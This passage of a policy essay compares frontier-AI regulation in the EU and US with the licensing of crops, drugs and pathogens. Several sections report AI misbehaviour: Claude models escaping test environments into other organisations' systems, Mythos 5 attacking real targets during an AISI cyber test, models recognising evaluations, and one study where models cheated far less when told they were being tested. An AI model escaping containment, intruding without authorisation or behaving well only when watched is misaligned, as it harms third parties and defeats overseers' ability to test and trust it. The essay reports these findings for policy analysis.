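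The main difficulty with triggers based on test results is that failing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. A model that fails with a simple instruction may succeed when testers give it better tools and more time. Officials also cannot run the tests until a model exists, so these triggers give them little control over training.

Someone must also decide which abilities to test, and regulators have a poor record of listing dangerous properties in advance, as with the persistent insecticides of the 1950s. The NSA's threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

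The NSA's tests are classified. There is a reasonable case for this, because published tests could show attackers what to try and help developers train a model to score just below the threshold. But it means a developer has to ask whether a model is covered. Plant breeders can similarly send APHIS an "Am I Regulated?" inquiry, but they can read the rule first.

### Triggers based on the company

In California, any company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer", but most of the duties apply only to "large" ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliated companies.

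Biotechnology law has no close counterpart to a revenue test. A university and Bayer had to answer the same questions about the same plant, and the cost of answering them helped keep small developers out. A revenue test avoids that problem. It also suits hazards that arise inside the company, such as the theft of a model or staff using a powerful one before anyone outside has examined it.

But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A new laboratory with rich investors and few customers could train one of the world's most capable models while earning less than $500 million a year. California would then apply only its lighter duties, even though the laboratory may have less experience managing the risks than its larger rivals.

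### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. All of them must respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. Developers of models with systemic risk must in addition:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
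- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

The legal test for systemic risk is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Crossing the 10²⁵ threshold only creates a presumption that they do. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that its model is not that capable, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is just as capable, which lets it cover efficient models like DeepSeek's. The EU's 2026 law on gene-edited plants similarly uses a trigger based on process, followed by a test based partly on the product.

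The safety standard is much vaguer than the trigger. The Act does not specify how much systemic risk is acceptable. Companies that follow a voluntary code of practice set their own limits, explain them, and report to the Commission on each model by the time it goes on the market.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information and carry out its own evaluation of a model. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

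### California, New York and Illinois

California adopted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophe as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model when releasing it. It must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

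The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that SB 53 leaves companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while officials check their claims. The law contains no safety test of its own. According to Brookings, much of it requires what the major companies already said they did. That makes it easy to obey, but a company that breaks its own published framework, for example by releasing a model that fails tests it promised the model would pass, can now face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

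New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended version dropped the prohibition. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the amendment, signed in March 2026, brought New York's law into line with California's. When the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, New York will have a dedicated oversight office and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's.

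Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law that adds audits. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as sharing the same scope, definitions and core duties. The audits fill a gap, because a published framework is of limited value if nobody outside the company checks whether staff follow it.

These laws may not last in their present form. KPMG (2026) notes that the federal government may challenge or override some state AI laws, but that these three could become a de facto national standard if Congress passes nothing.

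### Executive Order 14409 and the federal review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review with AI developers. A developer can ask whether its model is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

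The order sets no standard for a model to meet and no procedure for officials to follow if they find a problem. It also states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On paper, the review is weaker than the FDA's voluntary consultation on engineered food, because the FDA can take unsafe food off the market.

Within a month the government had more influence than the text suggests. CP24's *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026) reported in late June that OpenAI would offer its new model only to government-approved partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, 2026). In July CNBC reported,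 in a story reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the government was deciding which companies could use the latest models, a choice developers had previously made. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases.

In October, Conner (2026) called this a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. The term fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, but developers get less from this system than they would from a licensing law, which normally has published conditions and a way to appeal. Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking. A company that refuses a White House request may break no law, but it has good reason to worry about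 its government contracts and how officials will treat it later.

Outsiders cannot check how the review is supposed to work, because the framework for it was still unpublished on 13 October. Officials completed the framework on 1 August and showed it to selected companies, mostly leaving out smaller and open-source developers (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it, and the campaign group Protect Democracy sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

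*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the policy, that the plan would not apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If so, whether a model is reviewed would also depend on how its developer distributes it. The exemption matters little while open models are less capable than the best closed ones, since a capability threshold would exclude most of them anyway. It would matter a great deal if open models caught up, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall one that thousands of people have copied.

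### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check them again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

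The Accord had no deadlines at first. In December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a first review by the board committee |

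A frontier AI company comes under the Accord only by signing it. A rival that did not sign has no obligations under it, however dangerous its models are. The companies also write the standards they will be audited against, and the auditors have no deadline. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding", though its text leaves room for later laws. Outside audits should still be better than companies vouching for themselves, provided the auditors can see enough and say publicly what they find.

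### Which rules can stop a release?

The table classifies the rules in the same way as those for crops.

| Rule | Trigger | Standard | Burden of proof | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Reduce systemic risk | Developer must document safety; Commission needs grounds to restrict a model | Development and after release |
| State laws | More than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties depending on revenue | Mainly the company's own framework | State must show a violation | Mainly at release and afterwards |
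| Federal review | Classified cyber tests | None published | None set by the order | Before release to partners |
| White House Accord | Signature | Companies' own controls | Company must satisfy its auditor and board | Training and use |

Only the EU has a clear legal power to take a frontier model off the market. Even there, a developer can launch a model without approval, so the Commission would usually be acting after people had started using it. Bayer, by contrast, could not import its MON 94100 oilseed rape until the Commission authorised it. A recall would work fairly well for a model that runs on the developer's computers, but hardly at all for one with open weights.

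The three state laws do not let officials block a release. Their penalties are also small for companies of this size. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million.

The order gives the federal government no licensing power, yet the government's request about GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of a government holding back a frontier model. Such requests work quickly, which is useful if a model is dangerous. But they depend on who is in the White House and whether the company wants to cooperate, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials would treat two similar models alike.

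Some harm can happen before a product is released. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed testing incidents. LibertyLink rice escaped from field trials and reached consumers before anyone had approved it for sale. California partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The Accord's controls are supposed to cover training. The EU's position is less clear, because the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market.

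## Whether frontier AI should need a licence

Proposals to license frontier AI are usually modelled on drug regulation. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this approach "approval regulation", in which a developer must run tests and a regulator may block the next step based on the results. The EU's treatment of Bayer's MON 94100 oilseed rape fits that definition, but California's SB 53 does not, because a company that publishes a worrying test result can still release the model.

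Some people want governments to require regulatory approval for AI now. Others would make companies disclose more and have officials check the disclosures, so that lawmakers can write better rules later. Others expect powerful models to spread no matter what governments do, and would rather regulate how people use them and strengthen society's defences.

### The case for a licence

A licence can apply before a company trains a model, or at least before anyone outside the company uses it. Supporters think this early control is necessary because a model may cause harm before its release. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also describes risks as now emerging earlier, during development. However, AISI does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

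A rule that covered only sales would have missed an incident in one of AISI's own tests, because no customer was involved. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of the 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

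The incident is also a warning to supporters of licensing, since a licence would mean more tests like this one. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, much as biologists put off two kinds of experiment in 1974. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI then tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designs them. It could resume most of the work about two months after reporting the incident.

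Licensing also changes what companies do before they apply. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a regulator usually wants more evidence than a company would collect for itself, so the company tests more. Officials can also insist on how the company runs the tests, because they need the results to decide. A company that expects to seek approval for many future products also has a good reason not to mislead the regulator. This incentive should be strong for AI developers, which release new models every few months.

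The most ambitious bill in Congress is the Ban Superintelligence Act, backed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that under the bill a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI. Its secretary would define "advanced", adjust the threshold as the technology changed, and have complete access to developers' computers and buildings. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. Letting the secretary adjust the threshold would keep it from going out of date, as fixed thresholds do, but would give one official enormous power over an industry.

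A draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block unsafe models without requiring prior approval for every model, so this could be much less restrictive than a licence.

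Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is sceptical of new rules but finds one idea practical in principle, which is to make companies evaluate an internal model before using it to build its successor. Lorica asks who would set the criteria and decide that the model was safe enough. Any licensing law has to specify this. Otherwise, companies will be unable to predict the result of an application, and officials will be able to refuse or approve almost anything.

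### The case for gathering evidence first

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. This is Collingridge's dilemma with less time to resolve it, because AI changes so quickly. *Trust but Verify* recommends writing the first laws so that they produce evidence, as SB 53 does through its disclosure rules.

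AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds a similar emphasis on transparency in the New York and Illinois laws. Carnegie does not think transparency will always be enough. It wants California to get better at evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

American drug law began in much the same way. The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but not review them before they went on sale. In 1938 Congress added that review, and in 1962 it required proof that drugs worked. Carpenter and Ezell stress that the later rules depended on advances in pharmacology and statistics, so if the government had demanded full clinical trials in 1906, hardly anyone would have known how to run them.

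The same history also shows that learning this way can do serious harm, since the 1938 law followed a poisonous medicine that killed more than 100 people. Carpenter and Ezell accept that the worst AI risks could create conditions that are hard to escape, and then there might be no chance to apply the lesson. In the worked example of a harmful technology, learning from use was worthwhile only because the regulator could stop its use in time. The case for gathering evidence first is therefore good for hazards that produce small incidents before large ones, as cyberattacks do, but much weaker for those that give no warning.

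### The case for regulating uses and building defences

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, licensing the most advanced developers would mainly delay when criminals get a given ability. They therefore want a broad set of defences, and call resilience the most neglected. Resilience means limiting the damage when something goes wrong, for example by repairing vulnerable software faster or making sure a hospital can work without its computers.

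Kapoor and colleagues also argue that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor had already developed a related view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. If change is slow, institutions have time to adapt, and regulators can deal with each use as it appears. Lorica would regulate these uses mostly through existing industry-specific laws.

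Crops provide some support for this position, since resistant weeds and dicamba drift came from how farmers used the crops. AI poses similar problems. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. A licence for the model would not settle whether an electricity company should let it control the grid.

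But a rule on use works only on people who obey it, and the hacker who breaks into the electricity company will not. Repairing old software across a whole economy also takes years. Rules on use also do little about accidents inside an AI company, since nobody outside is using the model yet. Kapoor and colleagues concede that slowing change can provide valuable time. They object to making delay the main way of keeping people safe, so one could accept most of their argument and still support a narrow licence.

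### Can a regulator license a model?

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make drug approval workable, including that the regulator knows what it is licensing. A medicine's molecule stays the same from the first trial to the pharmacy, but an AI model's risks can change after approval if someone retrains it on new data or connects it to better tools. It can be unclear what to license even before any changes. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model with different safeguards, so a licence could cover the model, each product or both.

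Regulating changes to a licensed model seems manageable if the model stays on the developer's own computers. The licence could list the changes a company may make and require a new application for the rest. This is much harder for open-weight models, which anyone can alter. Customisation also makes it harder to learn from experience, because thousands of reports about differently modified models may not add up to good evidence the way thousands of reports about one pill do.

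The developers are easier to identify. Six companies signed the White House Accord, and few others can afford to train a frontier model. Carpenter and Ezell thought in 2024 that rising costs would probably keep the number small, but warned that more efficient methods could allow smaller organisations to join them. DeepSeek's V3 showed how much more efficient those methods could be. A licence limited to the frontier would therefore have a manageable number of applicants, but other organisations would soon have dangerous models too.

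#### What the tests can measure

Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong with a medicine. They have studied liver damage for decades, for example, and can use large trials to estimate how often a drug will cause it. Carpenter and Ezell found no comparable indicators of catastrophic risk from AI. They compare red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, to the financial stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, because testers tend to study disasters they have already imagined.

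Cyberattack is now a partial exception. AISI builds simulated networks, called ranges, and counts how often a model can break all the way through one. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed one range in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but the test measures a definite ability and officials can repeat it, so they could base a licence on it.

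Tests of whether a model behaves well are harder to rely on, because models increasingly recognise them. A model can, however, suspect a test without acting differently because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to separate the two. An investigator examined signals inside the model, and a judge scored each test transcript from 1 to 10 for whether awareness of being tested had shaped what the model did. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic published little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the safety results for the effect of awareness.

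A small experiment suggests that the effect could be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat by taking a shortcut, then told them in one added line that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
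| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the task was an artificial one. But if a licensing test had the same effect on Fable 5.2 as that line, officials would see only about a fifth of the cheating. Drug trials don't have this problem, because a patient's liver reacts to a medicine in the same way whether or not a regulator is watching.

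A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident, in which the model had tried to attack real people by tampering with software that others rely on. In the recreated tests, Mythos 5 often used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results. A regulator therefore cannot assume that every model behaves somewhat worse in the world than in the test.

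#### What the regulator can see

A regulator also has to be able to tell when development and testing are happening. Clinical trials involve hospitals, funders and registered products, so they are hard to hide. AI tests happen inside a company, and the company may not know everything that happened in them.

Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found the first three of the four break-ins by its Claude models, which it disclosed in July 2026. The search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff preparing material for the evaluation group METR found a fourth case, which dated from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. The company deserves credit for looking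 again, but a regulator relying on its first disclosure would have had an incomplete list.

Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Their argument is most convincing for the largest training runs, because companies that rent out computing power could detect these from their size, as Carpenter and Ezell note.

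Monitoring AI agents inside a company is getting harder. Developers typically use one model to review another's actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

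Inspecting frontier AI on the scale of other industries would also require many people. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Even long-established regulators fall behind. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

#### Whether anyone can enforce the rule

Drug regulators get help from doctors and insurers, who usually won't prescribe or cover unapproved medicines. AI has no similar group of professionals between the developer and the user. A failed drug can also stay on a shelf for years without much danger, but a thief who copies an unreleased model can start using it straight away.

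Strict rules in one country might also move development to another. Carpenter and Ezell's history of medicines is a little reassuring, since Europe used to have weaker rules and moved towards American standards. A licence in the United States alone would cover most of the leading developers, but it would be much less effective if foreign developers, or open-weight models a few months behind, could do the same damage.

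Carpenter and Ezell concluded that the greatest obstacles to licensing were enforcement and the lack of well-defined risks, though they thought governments might overcome both. Since then, testing has improved enough to support a licence for cyber capabilities. A general licence that required a model to be "safe" would still be very hard to administer. Tests often could not show whether a model was safe, so the outcome would depend on who bore the burden of proof, and officials would either refuse nearly every application or approve most of them on trust.

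### A licence for research: the Select Agent Program

The United States already licenses some research before it leads to a product. The Federal Select Agent Program covers more than 80 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including the bacterium that causes anthrax. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) examines the program as a precedent for AI. A laboratory needs a certificate from the CDC, the public health agency, or from APHIS, the animal and plant health agency, before it may possess any of these agents. The FBI vets the people involved. Inspectors visit before the laboratory starts work, return at least once every three years for the certificate's renewal, and also make unannounced visits.

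Some experiments need separate permission, such as giving a pathogen resistance to a drug. From 2014 to 2021, laboratories submitted 113 requests for experiments that might need it. Officials decided that 20 did, and refused eight of those. Between 2003 and 2016, they also suspended or withdrew the registration of ten organisations, when about 300 were registered.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya take these figures as evidence that the programme works. The figures show that officials are willing to say no, which regulators of engineered crops have rarely done on safety grounds, but not how many accidents the refusals prevented. All three experts who told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that the programme was effective had worked for the CDC, so their opinion is not very strong evidence either.

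The programme has drawbacks too. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, more than 20% of researchers who used these agents said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% had spent research money on security upgrades. One researcher faced a year's wait for registration.

The programme's main failure is that it did not anticipate new hazards. Congress and officials built it up after terrorist incidents, and it regulates a list of agents already known to be dangerous. A scientist who makes an unlisted virus more infectious may need no certificate, although many experts think engineered pathogens could cause the worst pandemics. In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council considered replacing the list with predictions based on an organism's DNA. It concluded that sufficiently reliable predictions were decades away.

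Canada does better by combining a list with a broader rule. Anyone doing potentially dangerous research on pathogens needs a licence, even if the pathogen is newly engineered, and must assess the risks and plan how to control them. Stricter requirements apply to work with agents on the list. Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommend a similar combination for AI, with fixed rules for known dangers and a case-by-case assessment for the rest. They suggest slowing or pausing development where experts can't assess a risk at all.

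This is a sensible design, but the 2010 committee's conclusion is a problem for the case-by-case part. If experts cannot predict what an altered virus will do, requiring an assessment may produce only a guess. The same could happen with assessments of AI models before they are trained.

Two of the programme's practical lessons apply more directly to AI. Unannounced inspections found more high-risk violations than announced ones, because laboratories could tidy up before a visit they expected. AI regulators have a similar reason to want tests that neither the company nor the model can recognise. Outside testing is also useful, because staff might find an outsider's result harder to ignore than their own. Staff at Dugway, a US Army facility, shipped anthrax after ignoring their own tests, which had shown that concentrations were still too high.

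### How far the comparison with biotechnology holds

The biggest difference is that fears about recombinant DNA shrank as scientists tested them, which allowed the NIH to relax its guidelines every few months, while fears about AI and cyberattack have grown. Carnegie notes that once-hypothetical risks are now documented, and that models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and got into outside databases without permission.

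Governments would do better to tighten or loosen the rules as evidence comes in than to copy the NIH's timetable without looking at the results. The evidence on cyberattack now supports stricter rules, but it does not show that every feared harm from AI has become more likely. A model's success at breaking into a network is poor evidence about whether it could help someone make a pathogen or whether AI could escape human control. Each of these risks needs its own tests, just as a crop needs separate tests for whether it is toxic and whether it will spread as a weed.

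Software also spreads more easily than seed. A farmer needs a season to multiply a new variety, which grows only in suitable soil and weather, but anyone with a model's files can copy them at once and run the model wherever there are enough chips. A crop's slow spread gives regulators time to notice a problem. The argument from irreversibility is therefore strong when a developer releases a model's parameters or fails to protect them from theft, but weaker when it sells access that it can withdraw.

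Models also change more often than crops. An approved plant keeps the same inserted gene from year to year, while a developer may alter a model several times in a year. The EU's ten-year authorisations would be too long for AI, and a licensing office that took two years over each application would mostly be assessing obsolete models.

Few companies develop frontier AI, so it is easier to control than gene editing, which thousands of laboratories can do. But the NIH could influence scientists because it funded their research. Frontier AI companies raise their money privately, so a government that wants the same influence needs a law or the kind of informal pressure the White House applied to OpenAI.

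Writers who draw lessons for AI from biotechnology disagree about which part of its history to follow. Anderson-Samways and Acharya want governments to license risky AI research in advance, as they do with pathogen research. Carpenter and Ezell, who draw on the regulation of medicines, would learn from lighter rules before deciding whether approval regulation can work. Blue and Hogan treat the Asilomar conference on biotechnology as a warning. They think AI researchers, who met at the same place in 2017 to agree on principles for their own field, repeated its mistake of leaving the public out.

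Parson points out that "artificial intelligence" covers activities with very different risks. A single licence for "frontier AI" could therefore repeat the EU's mistake with GMOs, which was to treat very different products alike because they were made in similar ways. A licence for particular dangerous abilities would avoid this, but it would miss any ability that nobody had thought to list, just as the Select Agent Program misses agents that aren't on its list.

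### Company influence and public support

AI companies were among the first to ask for licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed it to a Senate committee in May 2023, and Carpenter and Ezell list Microsoft among those who made similar proposals that year. Monsanto made a similar request for federal rules in 1986. A licence can reassure the public and keep out smaller competitors, and the companies may also believe it would make people safer. It is not clear from their requests alone which of these they wanted most.

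AI companies' later lobbying shows more clearly which rules they find acceptable. In 2024 Anthropic asked California's lawmakers to weaken a bill, SB 1047, so that the state would mostly act after a disaster instead of punishing unsafe practices beforehand. Lawmakers adopted much of what Anthropic asked for, but the governor vetoed the bill.

In October 2026 Anthropic reportedly gave members of Congress a draft bill that would limit government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics called the proposal autocratic and accused it of letting technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. This criticism is partly unfair, because any law that lets officials block a model needs some threshold. A better objection is that a company should not have so much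 say over when its own products can be blocked. Requiring the danger to be imminent would also defeat much of the purpose of a licence, which is to let officials act while the danger is still uncertain.

People also move between the companies and the groups that advise governments. Carnegie's report discloses that, since working on it, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives reports of AI incidents, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves are weak evidence of capture, as they were for Monsanto, because few people understand the subject and many organisations want to hire them. Some of the money for expertise in this debate also comes from outside the companies. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, supported Carpenter and Ezell.

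The greater risk is probably that developers hold the evidence. Anthropic found its four incidents in its own records, and the public learned of them because the company chose to publish. Crop regulators at least received a dossier before deciding. A licence would give AI regulators a similar dossier, but it could also protect the companies that can afford to prepare one, as the cost of crop approvals did. Exempting developers whose models fall well short of the frontier would reduce that effect.

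Americans say they want more regulation of AI. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58% of adults were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating it, and 21% that it would go too far. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. The Gallup result is more useful because the question included a trade-off. But neither survey asked people to choose between a licence, compulsory disclosure and rules on use, so advocates of all three can cite the results.

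After the midterm elections of November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for Democrats to put a pause on advanced AI development at the top of their agenda. Wilkins reports that it is unclear whether more moderate Democrats will back the Ban Superintelligence Act.

Public support could also change once a licence had visible effects. Unlike the first engineered crops, AI has benefits that many voters can see, and they would notice if an official held back a model they wanted. A serious accident could instead increase support for licensing. European attitudes to engineered food changed greatly in the three years after 1996, so a poll from 2025 is a poor guide to what voters will accept from a future regulator.
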